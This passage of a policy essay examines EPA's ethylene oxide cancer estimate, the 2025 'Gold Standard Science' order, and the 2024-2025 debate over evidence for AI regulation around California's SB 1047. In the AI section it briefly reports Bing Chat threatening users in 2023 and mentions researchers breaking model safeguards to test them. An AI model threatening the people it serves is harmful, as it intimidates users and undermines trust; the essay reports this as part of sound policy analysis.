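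The figure of 15,000 is high but not impossible, since breast cancer alone affects about one American woman in eight. A large background rate does not contradict EPA's model, which estimates only the cancer that a plant's gas adds to the background. If natural ethylene oxide already causes some cancers, a little more should add to them roughly in proportion. This supports a straight line at low doses, but it does not show that EPA's line has the right slope. To establish the slope, scientists would need to know how much ethylene oxide comes from the body, tobacco smoke and the surrounding air, and EPA acknowledges that these quantities remain uncertain.

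### The petition and the appeals court

In 2018 the American Chemistry Council filed a correction request under the Data Quality Act, objecting to EPA's use of the 2016 value in its national estimates of cancer risk from air pollution. EPA denied the request in 2021 and rejected an appeal in 2022. The petitioners faced the usual presumption in favor of peer-reviewed work.

By then EPA had used the value in a binding rule, which the companies could challenge in court. In August 2020, during President Trump's first term, the agency tightened its limits for a group of chemical plants. It had found that the most exposed neighbors faced a cancer risk four times the level it generally accepts, mostly because of ethylene oxide. Manufacturers asked EPA to use the Texas estimate, which Texas had finalized only after the comment period closed. EPA reopened the question, took more comments and in December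 2022 kept its own figure.

The manufacturers lost in the D.C. Circuit in August 2024. In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Garcia wrote that the court owes EPA "an extreme degree of deference" when the agency evaluates scientific data in its own field. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, issued less than two months earlier, did not help the companies because their main dispute was about statistics, not the meaning of a statute.

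The companies had some reasonable criticisms. NIOSH had few measurements of the gas from before 1978 and estimated earlier exposures from records such as the volume of each plant's sterilizers. EPA's advisers had called some of those estimates "unlikely" and "surprising". The companies also accused EPA of choosing its model by "simply eyeballing" a graph. Garcia found that EPA had answered each point. Its advisers had still considered the NIOSH data the best available, and the agency had used two statistical measures of fit as well as the graph. It needed the graph because those measures assess fit across the whole range of exposures rather than at the low end.

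The court asked only whether EPA had departed from "a rational course". Its ruling therefore means the number was a reasonable choice. The same judges might have upheld a lower number if EPA had explained it equally well.

Texas argued in a supporting brief that EPA had not properly accounted for how many children the women workers had. Women with fewer children have a higher risk of breast cancer, and women who stay longer in factory jobs may have fewer children, so long exposure could look more harmful than it is. The court declined to consider this argument because the companies themselves had not raised it.

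In 2025 the National Academies published a review of the Texas assessment. EPA's 2026 notice cites that review alongside the Science Advisory Board's review of the federal estimate, to show that authoritative bodies had examined both. But peer reviewers can find serious fault with a document, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 2,000 don't deserve equal weight just because both were reviewed.

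### The campaign to end the program

A company that objects to an IRIS value may have to contest it in every rule that uses it. Abolishing the program would be simpler, and industry groups and their allies in Congress have pressed for that.

Their complaints about the program had some basis. Assessments can take decades, and Congress never passed a law creating IRIS. GAO has listed EPA's chemical assessments among the government's high-risk programs since 2009. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found EPA's draft formaldehyde assessment hard to follow and told the agency to explain better how it selected and weighed studies. Later reviews by the National Academies found considerable improvement.

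The case for keeping the IRIS program depends on its separation from the offices that write rules. Its scientists worked in EPA's research office, where they did not have to defend a particular limit or worry about whether a factory could meet it. Using a single value also stopped each office from choosing the figure that suited its own rule.

The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump administration, proposed eliminating IRIS. NRDC traces much of the administration's policy on carcinogens to the same plan. In 2025 Republicans in both houses of Congress introduced the No IRIS Act, which would bar EPA from using the program's assessments in rules. That July EPA announced that it would close its research office.

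Regulators would still need a risk estimate without the program. Under EPA's 2026 proposal, officials would consider "other EtO risk values, ranges, or additional means to assess risk" in later rules. The offices that write the rules, and the appointees who run them, would then have much more say over the science.

People living near the plants may also lose a source of information. In August 2026, Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's cancer risk estimates for the year were missing. These estimates succeeded the ones that the American Chemistry Council had tried to correct in 2018.

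### Exemptions for about 40 plants

EPA applied the 2016 value to commercial sterilizers in April 2024. The rule tightened the limits on vents, for the first time regulated gas that leaks into the air of the buildings, and required most plants to measure their emissions continuously. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Announced it Will Reconsider Emissions Standards for Carcinogen (Ethylene Oxide)* notes that EPA found high lifetime cancer risks around 23 of the 88 plants. According to Earthjustice's *EPA Bows to Corporate Polluters, Abandons Duty to Protect Public*, the agency expected the rule to cut the industry's emissions by more than 90 percent and the number of people at unacceptable risk by 92 percent.

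The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a plant from such limits for up to two years at a time if the technology to meet them is not available and national security justifies the exemption. When the Biden administration announced the rule, the White House said exemptions would be appropriate for sterilizers trying in good faith to comply, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported. On July 17, 2025, President Trump exempted about 40 plants for two years beyond their deadlines, which fell in 2026 or 2027. Until the exemptions end, these plants need only meet the older limits.

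Trump could exempt the plants without disputing the cancer estimate, because the legal test for an exemption does not mention risk. Community and environmental groups sued over the exemptions in January 2026, and their lawsuit therefore concerns technology and national security. The plaintiffs say that several exempted plants already had the necessary controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Medical Sterilizer Plant Emission Exemption Draws Suit* (2026). NRDC, one of the plaintiffs, says that one of the plants sterilizes spices and nuts.

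EPA's own figures cast doubt on the claim that the technology does not exist. Three-quarters of the plants already remove 99.6 percent of the gas from the rooms where products air out after treatment, and half remove 99.9 percent. But these figures cover only one source of emissions, and do not show whether the plants could act in time to capture the gas leaking into the rest of the building.

The supply argument is stronger. EPA (2026) says that sterilizers treat 20 billion devices a year with ethylene oxide, half of those used in the United States, and that many of these devices cannot be safely sterilized any other way. EPA also says that the Food and Drug Administration had raised concerns about the 2024 rule. Sudden closures can cause shortages, as when Illinois shut a sterilizer in Willowbrook in 2019 and hospitals ran short of some breathing tubes for children.

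Cost alone would not cause such a shortage. EPA estimates that its proposal to weaken the 2024 rule would save about $43 million a year, or about a fifth of a cent per device. The risk is that particular plants will close because they cannot install equipment in time or raise the money for it. That is a good reason to give those plants more time, but a weaker one for letting every plant emit more gas permanently.

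EPA also counts "countless lives" saved from infections as a benefit of its proposal but does not estimate how many. In 1991 Judge Smith refused to let the agency defend its asbestos ban with unquantified benefits of this kind.

### The 2026 proposal

EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the sterilizer rule, and a year later it proposed to drop the limits based on cancer risk. The White House budget office cleared the proposal in about a week, which Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves EPA EtO NESHAP NPRM* (2026) described as quick. EPA would keep many of the limits based on available technology, but plants could replace continuous measurement with periodic tests and indirect checks. The largest plants would have to remove 99.6 percent of the gas from their aeration rooms instead of 99.9 percent, which would let out four times as much gas.

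EPA gives a legal reason that does not depend on the science. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to examine the remaining risk within eight years of setting limits for an industry, and separately to review the available technology at least every eight years. Because Congress required repeated reviews only of technology, EPA now reads the act as allowing only one risk review, which it did in 2006. In 2024 the agency had reasoned that nothing in the act forbids another.

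The statute's text gives the new reading some support because Congress mentioned the eight-year deadline twice. EPA also says technology reviews can account for how dangerous a pollutant is by accepting higher costs to control the worst ones. But the reading would leave EPA's 2006 conclusion in place even though the agency later replaced the estimate behind it with one 57 times higher. EPA could still consider better evidence in a technology review, but it could not use that evidence alone to require a plant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The reading would also protect companies when a new study is mistaken, because EPA could not use a second risk review to impose tighter limits based on it.

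If EPA makes this its final reason and someone sues, judges will decide for themselves what the act means. If they agree with EPA, a later administration would have to persuade Congress to restore the risk-based limits, even if it found stronger evidence. The same argument would threaten the 2024 limits for other chemical plants, which also rest on a second risk review. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) reported that the administration had exempted scores of facilities from the 2024 rule and was working to rewrite it.

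EPA's scientific reason is that the 2016 value is too uncertain to use. In its fact sheet, EPA presents this under the heading of "Gold Standard Science", a reference to the president's 2025 order, and calls the science behind the 2024 rule outdated. It is more careful in the Federal Register notice, where it writes that it is "not entirely clear" how many new studies or methods have appeared and that new information could plausibly change its view. It proposes no replacement value and asks the public for evidence.

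The uncertainties it describes in detail are the ones in the 2019 memo, and EPA knew about them when it used the value in its 2020 rule and defended that rule in court. They are large enough to change the result for some plants. If the true risk were five times lower than estimated, a plant with an estimated risk of 400 cancers per million would fall to 80, below EPA's usual limit of 100, but one with an estimated risk above 500 would still exceed it. EPA could have shown the public how far the uncertainty undermined the rule by working out which of the 23 high-risk plants fell into each group.

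The notice cites two studies of workers published in 2025. One extended the follow-up of a large American group to 62 years and examined deaths from breast cancer, and the other used updated death records for workers who made ethylene oxide. The studies are good reasons to revisit a value based on older records. But they appeared after EPA announced its reconsideration, and the agency has not said whether they point to a higher or lower risk.

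New evidence explains the 2016 increase, but new decision-makers explain most of what came later. Texas modeled the same workers differently, and the exemptions did not depend on the cancer evidence. EPA says that an agency may reconsider a rule after a change of administration, and courts have long agreed. The party in power does not explain everything, though, because the first Trump administration's EPA put the 2016 value into a binding rule.

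Public comments on the proposal closed in May 2026. A coalition of health and environmental groups argued in Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) that adopting it would be unlawful. EPA still listed it as a proposal in June, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Lawsuits by the sterilizer industry and community groups against the 2024 rule are on hold while the agency decides. Sterilizers without an exemption must still meet the 2024 limits as their deadlines arrive.

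## The 2025 gold standard science order: appointees as judges

When EPA proposed to drop its cancer-based limits on ethylene oxide, it cited "Gold Standard Science", a phrase from an executive order that President Trump signed on May 23, 2025. The order lists nine criteria for the science that federal agencies produce and use. It also has a political appointee in each agency judge whether employees have broken the order's rules. In Trump's first term, EPA tried to write a narrower requirement into its own regulations, but a court annulled it within four weeks.

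### The 2021 data rule

EPA published the earlier rule on January 6, 2021, two weeks before President Biden took office. It covered what EPA called pivotal science, the dose-response studies that drive a major regulation or an influential assessment. EPA would give "greater consideration" to a study if outside experts could obtain its data, even under restricted access, and reanalyze them. The rule applied to company research as well as to the federally funded research that the Shelby Amendment covers (Federal Register, 2021).

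Outsiders had good reason to want the data, as the flawed Ohio benzene study shows. But researchers usually promise confidentiality to the people they study, a constraint that doesn't apply to animal tests. A preference for open data would therefore tend to shift weight from studies of people to animal tests, which usually require more extrapolation to everyday human exposure.

The EPA Administrator could restore a study's full weight case by case, for example if the data were older than the rule or a third party had already reanalyzed them. The six-city study, a leading study of fine-particle air pollution, met both conditions. But the rule did not require the Administrator to exempt it, so a political appointee would have decided how much it counted.

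EPA had issued the rule under its "housekeeping" authority, the power to manage its internal affairs, which covers only procedure. The Environmental Defense Fund and two Montana groups sued on January 11. According to EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), the court ruled on January 27 that the rule was substantive, because setting how the agency weighs evidence determines outcomes. EPA, by then under new leadership, asked the court to annul the rule, and Judge Brian Morris did so on February 1 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). He did not have to decide whether open data make a study more trustworthy.

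Trump issued the 2025 order under a different power, a statute that lets presidents regulate the conduct of federal employees.

### The stated reasons

The order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), opens by citing falling public confidence in scientists. It also cites retractions of federally funded research for falsified data, and most researchers' belief that science faces a reproducibility crisis, meaning that other teams often cannot confirm published results.

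The order's first example of government misuse of science is that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) included edits from a teachers' union in its advice on reopening schools during the Covid pandemic. Another is the use of a climate scenario that assumes more coal burning by 2100 than estimates of recoverable coal would allow. A worst-case scenario can help someone design a sea wall, but the order is right that presenting it as likely misleads people.

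The best example is the North Atlantic right whale. According to the order, the National Marine Fisheries Service based an opinion on a worst-case projection of the whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and its proposed measures could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the opinion because looking for the worst case had skewed the agency's approach to the evidence. On this account, the case resembles the chloroform ruling, in which the same court held EPA to its own view of the science. The case is a good argument against deliberate pessimism but a weaker one for having appointees judge the science, since a court had already corrected the agency.

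In a 2025 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America*, the White House promised that the order would stop people from misusing science to justify political ends.

### The nine criteria

The order defines gold standard science as science that is:

1. reproducible;
2. transparent;
3. open about error and uncertainty;
4. collaborative and interdisciplinary;
5. skeptical of its own findings and assumptions;
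6. built around hypotheses that evidence could disprove;
7. subject to unbiased peer review;
8. accepting of negative results;
9. free of conflicts of interest.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Lower Standards at NOAA Threaten People, Places, and Public Trust in Science* (2025) criticizes the order but concedes that few could argue with these qualities. The order also requires employees to use a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, much as the 2016 chemicals reform does and as Michaels and Monforton had urged.

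The White House science office, OSTP, defined the criteria in guidance dated June 23, 2025, and some of its definitions are demanding. OSTP (2025) defines reproducibility as independent researchers testing a hypothesis by several methods and consistently getting results that settle it. OMB's 2002 guidelines had asked only that a reanalysis of the same data give similar results. OSTP defines replicability separately, as repeating a study under the same conditions and getting the same result. Nobody can repeat the exposures of people who worked in sterilizing plants in the 1940s. Agencies only have to "prioritize" reproducible science, so the effect on such studies depends on how strictly an official reads that word.

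The guidance also asks agencies to discourage extrapolations that go well beyond the data, especially in regulation, but most chemical risk assessments need such extrapolations. In the veltrane example, the straight line and the curve with a safe threshold both extrapolate from the rats' dose to the workers'. An agency that avoided both would have no risk estimate, and since the benzene ruling OSHA cannot set a limit without one.

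Other parts of the guidance resemble what critics of industry science have long wanted, such as its calls for disclosing funding sources and publishing studies that found no effect. But the disclosure requirement applies to people who fund, review or carry out federal research, and does not clearly cover the appointees who judge violations.

### Caution, the Biden years and national security

Under section 4 of the order, employees should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Evidence can show that an assumption is unlikely, but whether it is overly precautionary depends on how people weigh needless costs against needless deaths. Assessors gave the straight line for veltrane a 40 percent chance of being right, so it is not highly unlikely. But it puts the risk a hundred times higher than the next curve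 does, and an official who opposed the limit could call that excessive caution. The order doesn't make clear whether an assumption must meet both descriptions before employees should avoid it. The exception for pertinent assumptions could also let an agency keep almost any assumption it wants.

Section 5 orders agencies to review their actions from January 20, 2021 to January 20, 2025, President Biden's term, including regulations and scientific evaluations, and to bring them into line with the order. A search for weak science would also cover earlier decisions, though a new administration may reasonably start with the recent ones it trusts least. The period includes the 2024 rule for sterilizers but excludes the 2016 cancer estimate behind it, as well as the 2020 rule for chemical plants in which Trump's EPA used the same estimate.

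The section also restored the scientific integrity policies that were in force the day before Biden took office. These policies protect research from improper influence. The section calls for new policies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views.

Section 8 lets agency heads decide, in their "sole and exclusive discretion", how far the order applies to foreign affairs, the military, national security and homeland security. This exception does more than protect sensitive information, which the order's disclosure clause already covers. It also frees these agencies from having to document uncertainty or weigh all the evidence. The exception could reach well beyond the armed forces, since the president exempted plants that sterilize medical devices from emission limits on national security grounds.

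### The appointee as judge

Section 7 requires each agency head to set up a process for evaluating alleged violations and to put a senior appointee in charge. A senior appointee is someone the president appointed, someone acting in such a post, or a political member of the senior civil service. The process must provide for correcting scientific information, consistent with the Data Quality Act. The appointee can refer employees for discipline if they may also have broken agency policies. The order allows the appointee to consult officials with scientific expertise when designing the process, but does not require a scientist's opinion in individual cases.

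For corrections, Section 7's reference to the Data Quality Act may preserve the usual presumption in favor of peer-reviewed work. But the order does not specify how strong the evidence of a violation must be or who must produce it.

Unless another law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to address a violation, and under section 9 the order creates no right to sue. Neither a scientist whose finding an appointee has changed nor a company whose complaint an appointee has dismissed can invoke the order in court. Courts can still strike down a regulation that rests on the changed finding, but a web page or nonbinding report usually cannot be reviewed, as was the case with EPA's report on secondhand smoke.

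Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, defended the arrangement as democratic, arguing that people appointed to represent the public should help direct research the public pays for (Daniel, 2025, *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*). This is a good argument about which questions to study and how cautious to be, which Weinberg also wanted to leave to politics. It is much weaker on whether a study had adequate controls, because winning an election doesn't make anyone better informed about that. But section 6 excludes the non-scientific side of agency decisions from the order, so the appointee's power covers mainly the questions on which Kratsios's argument is weakest.

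### Agency plans and the health department's report

In August 2025, agencies published their plans for applying the criteria. Daniel found that most of them promised to continue or expand existing policies, although the order used the language of reform. In *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, welcomed the chance to "reaffirm its continued commitment". NIH was also considering whether to stop approving the scientific content of its researchers' papers and check only that they comply with policy, which would reduce managers' control. But that June, 484 NIH employees had written to the director to argue that the administration applied academic freedom selectively, citing interrupted grants on Covid and health disparities.

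The health department's September 1, 2026 report (HHS 2026) describes a program that pays for independent repeats of important studies. It also describes researchers who published their trial of a faster way to choose antibiotics for bloodstream infections even though it found no benefit to patients. In both cases, the criteria encouraged better science without requiring an appointee to overrule anyone.

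The report gives less information about enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration tracks how many people request a formal ruling under its gold standard policy, but the report omits the number. It also gives no figures for violations or corrections anywhere in the department, so outsiders cannot tell how often appointees have used their power or against whom. The department admits that several of its divisions lack the staff to sustain high-quality science.

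### Climate.gov and the vaccine pages

On June 24, 2025, the day after OSTP issued its guidance, NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, redirected climate.gov to another site. NOAA had run climate.gov for about 15 years to explain climate science to the public. The notice, which SAN's *NOAA redirects climate.gov to its homepage* reproduces, attributed the change to the order, the guidance and three statutes, but did not name a criterion the site had failed. E&E News's *Trump admin scraps NOAA’s climate website* quotes a spokesperson as saying that NOAA wanted to "centralize and consolidate resources".

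The timing also suggests that the criteria did not cause the site's closure. Eos' *NOAA's Climate Website May Soon Shut Down* reported that most of the site's staff lost their jobs on May 31, after what a NOAA manager called a directive "from above" to remove their funding from a contract. OSTP defined the criteria more than three weeks later. If anything, the closure made the science less transparent. OPB's *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (2026) reported that most of the data remain on government servers but are hard to find, and that former employees are rebuilding the site.

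In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression of Science*, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), who work for a group that monitors changes to federal websites, also criticize the CDC's page on autism and vaccines. The page still has the heading that vaccines do not cause autism, but since November 2025 the text below it has called that statement "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a contribution from infant vaccines.

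No finite study can completely rule out an effect, as Weinberg showed for low doses of radiation. When decades of research have failed to find a danger that is still possible, assuming it exists is a good candidate for what the order calls a highly unlikely assumption. EPA treated doubts about a risk estimate for ethylene oxide as a reason to relax protection, while the CDC treated the lack of absolute proof of safety as a reason to doubt a vaccine. If officials can choose which uncertainties matter, the criteria do little to constrain them. In August 2026 Trump signed an order changing the childhood vaccine schedule, and The New York Sun's *Trump Signs Executive Order Overhauling Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) reported that the White House justified it as aligning with gold-standard science.

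### EPA's research office

For about half a century, most of EPA's research took place in its Office of Research and Development, separate from the offices that write rules. EPA moved some of its scientists into the rule-writing offices and others into a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, inside the Administrator's office. Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) dates the old office's closure to July 2025, when EPA announced it, while Gehrke and Pacenza date its dissolution to February 2026.

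The reorganization addressed a complaint that predated the Trump administration. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, notes that GAO and the National Academies had criticized the agency's management of research, including the office's isolation from the agency's scientific needs. Scientists who work beside rule-writers may study more useful questions, but they may also find it harder to report inconvenient findings.

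Critics and EPA disagree about how many people the change affected. Gehrke and Pacenza wrote that the new office had roughly 1,200 fewer employees than the old one. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* put the old office at more than 1,500 people the year before, and EPA (2026) put the new one at about 500, a difference of around 1,000. Some scientists moved to other offices, so these differences don't show how many EPA lost. In response to a report that scientists had been "laid off, reassigned or pressured to retire", EPA stated that it had laid off nobody from the old office as part of the reorganization, but its denial did not mention retirements.

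EPA also pointed out that a political appointee had led the old office under Biden, so the office was never completely independent. Requiring political approval for individual projects is a larger change. At the hearing in June 2026, Maureen Gwinn, the agency's top science official, confirmed that she had written a memo requiring the new office's scientific activities to be "supported by appropriate political leadership". She said the aim was to align research with the administration's priorities. She acknowledged some delays to research related to executive orders but gave no examples.

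The environmental group PEER counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists in 2026 up to early May, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that pace, EPA would publish about 180 studies in 2026, a little over half the 2024 total. Papers take months to appear, so the count is still weak evidence about the new office's effect. When the committee's Republican chairman asked whether science at EPA had grown stronger or weaker, Gwinn said it was too early to tell.

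EPA's 2026 statement also defends its decision to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. EPA says further reductions have become harder to model precisely, and that it will resume once its models meet its standards. OSTP's guidance, however, recommends reporting uncertain results with a range of error. A missing figure can count as zero in a comparison of costs and benefits, even when nobody believes the benefit is zero. EPA replies that it still considers the health effects, and that the Biden administration also left many pollutants without a dollar value.

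### Advisory committees and grants

Gehrke and Pacenza cite an analysis in Nature that found the administration had dissolved more than 100 science advisory committees. They also report that the Energy Department replaced its specialist committees with a single one, cutting membership from about 150 to 22, and cited gold standard science as the reason. These are critics' figures, and the health department's report and the House committee's paper give no comparable totals. Those two documents do show that some advisers remain, including the 37 members of EPA's Science Advisory Board, mostly from universities, and the outside committees the health department still relies on.

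None of the nine criteria favors a smaller committee, and the Energy Department had to decide which of two mattered more. One requires interdisciplinary work, which a single broad panel might help with. The other requires review by qualified experts, which a panel of 22 may not be able to provide in every field the department funds.

A rule that OMB proposed in May 2026 would extend appointees' control to research that has not yet begun. In the opinion article *Three Looming Executive Branch Threats to Science for the Public Good*, Krieger (2026) argued that the rule would put appointees in charge of all federal grant decisions, whatever they knew about the work, and let them end grants at will.

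### Sound criteria and the choice of judge

Some of the scientists who worry about the order have spent years arguing for its criteria. Seven scientists and journal editors, including Brian Nosek, who co-founded the Center for Open Science, wrote *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* as individuals (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). They shared the stated goals but advised agencies to apply the criteria mainly to findings that several kinds of study support, and less to single studies. They wrote that the studies showing that smoking causes lung cancer might not each satisfy every criterion, but together they do. The order's weight-of-evidence clause leaves room for this reading, but an appointee who wants to discard a finding can still test its studies one by one.

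They also argued that critics of a finding should meet the same criteria as its authors, or "the result is double standards and not gold standards". By that test, the administration has sometimes failed to follow its own order. Daniel quotes a former OSTP official who complained that the Energy Department skipped its usual peer review for a report playing down the effects of greenhouse gases. Gehrke and Pacenza report that EPA used the peer-review record to justify replacing its formaldehyde estimate, then asserted that the replacement did not need peer review. The seventh criterion would have required more review in both cases, whatever the reviewers concluded.

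The critics can also be selective. Gehrke and Pacenza discount newer ethylene oxide studies because industry paid for them. Industry funding is a good reason to examine a study closely, as the reviews of secondhand smoke showed, but it does not prove that a result is wrong.

A later president could keep the order's nine criteria and reverse its effects by appointing different people and amending section 5 to cover the years after January 2025. The new appointees could use the criterion on conflicts of interest to discard company studies, and could reject a safe threshold as an assumption untested at low doses. Manufacturers could still sue over any resulting regulation, but section 9 would prevent them from using the order to challenge the appointees' judgment.

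## The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, the year before the gold standard science order, politicians and researchers in California argued over whether the evidence about artificial intelligence was strong enough to justify a law. They were arguing about Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29.

The bill covered the largest AI models, defined by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have had to be able to turn such a model off. The bill did not require a license or official permission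 to train a model. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), three leading AI researchers and a law professor called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

### The veto

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked state senator Scott Wiener to set aside the bill he had written. She wrote in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, while discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images were already hurting people. She also objected that no standard tests yet existed to show a developer whether its model might cause a "critical harm", although the bill based liability on such tests.

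Her point about tests is a good argument against liability, because a company cannot reliably comply with a rule when nobody knows how to measure compliance. It is a weaker argument for waiting, since developers have less reason to build good tests if no law requires the results.

Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that she told him the bill had "very little public safety benefit". After the legislature softened the bill, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, who had sat on the science committee, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly. They said there was still no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They argued that controlling physical materials and tools was the better way to prevent biological and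 chemical weapons, because California could not stop someone from releasing a model in another state. But they supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its new requirement that developers report publicly. A coalition letter posted by NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he held that any law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. His main objection was that the bill regulated only large models, which might give the public a false sense of security because small, specialized models could be just as dangerous.

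This objection is reasonable, but it supports covering more models or choosing them differently, and the veto left every model uncovered. Newsom also did not say what findings would be enough, which repeats Wagner's rebuttal problem. By default, companies could build and release models as they chose, and the governor judged for himself that the evidence did not justify changing that. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He added that the companies acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary commitments.

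Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom would then work with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other outside experts on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models. Li had criticized the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

### How much evidence a law should need

Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers published a general argument about AI laws, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because otherwise a law might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They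 also pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in existing American and European rules.

The authors expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and they called for early-warning tests, more transparency and a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the blueprint resembled AI companies' recent promises to add particular safeguards once a model reached a particular capability. Under such a plan, people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

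Transformer also saw a problem with demanding direct evidence of a catastrophe, since people hope never to have any. If lawmakers wait for a warning sign and then need two years to pass a law, it may come too late. The newsletter therefore wanted governments to make companies adopt and follow such plans immediately, but thought it too early to fix the details in law, as it believed SB 1047 had done.

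Bommasani and his coauthors did not define "highly committal" or "high". A supporter of SB 1047 could argue that the bill was not highly committal because it had no licensing system, while an opponent could argue that its liability provisions made it highly committal. The opponent could then dismiss almost any evidence as falling short of a high standard.

In July 2025, an expanded group of 20 authors published a revised argument in the journal *Science*. They left out the sentence about a high evidentiary standard and focused mainly on how policy could speed up the production of evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a model's safeguards to test them. Doing so violates most companies'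 terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence, and acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation in the past.

### Why the existing evidence may mislead

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published between the two articles, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that the first had asked the wrong question. They claimed that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it.

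Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can check whether a model makes openly hateful statements and train it to stop, but it may still associate some groups with worse qualities in subtler ways. One review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many tests of a model's harmlessness mostly measured its general ability. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986.

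The bias can also exaggerate danger. A company may overstate its model's powers to impress customers, and a safety researcher may get more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to treat a lack of evidence of danger as weak proof of safety, but those reasons do not show that any particular danger is real.

### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about their work. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule. Most of the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose would produce information, as nutrition labels do. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a restriction on conduct, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules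 that produce information, since those rules would improve the understanding.

It can take much less evidence to justify testing a model than to justify banning it. In an invented example, releasing a certain kind of model might cause $10 billion of harm, and banning it would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. A ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 10 percent. But if a $10 million test would reveal whether the danger is real, the government could require the test and ban the model only if it is dangerous. The test saves $9 billion whenever the danger is real, so it is worth requiring if the chance is above about 0.1 percent. If the test also gave a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless models, the threshold would rise to about 0.7 percent. The test is worth much less if it often misses the danger, and nothing if nobody acts on the result.

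"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 objectives for regulation. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers of the most advanced models would register them, assess their risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. Developers would also document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures, publish redacted versions of these documents, and label AI-generated content. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the objectives and the United States only one, a government institute.

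One objection is the burden of paperwork. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, to which they reply that if a democracy decides to regulate because of new information, the information has served its purpose.

This argument is convincing about stricter rules but less so about lawsuits. A document that describes a danger honestly can look like an admission of guilt in court, and the paper quotes legal advice warning companies not to put such things in writing. Requiring documentation would make companies keep records, but it could not make them candid. Information can also affect a business without any further rule, as happened to cigarette makers when employers and agencies used the EPA's nonbinding report to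 restrict smoking. So a rule that only produces information still needs some justification, though much less than a ban.

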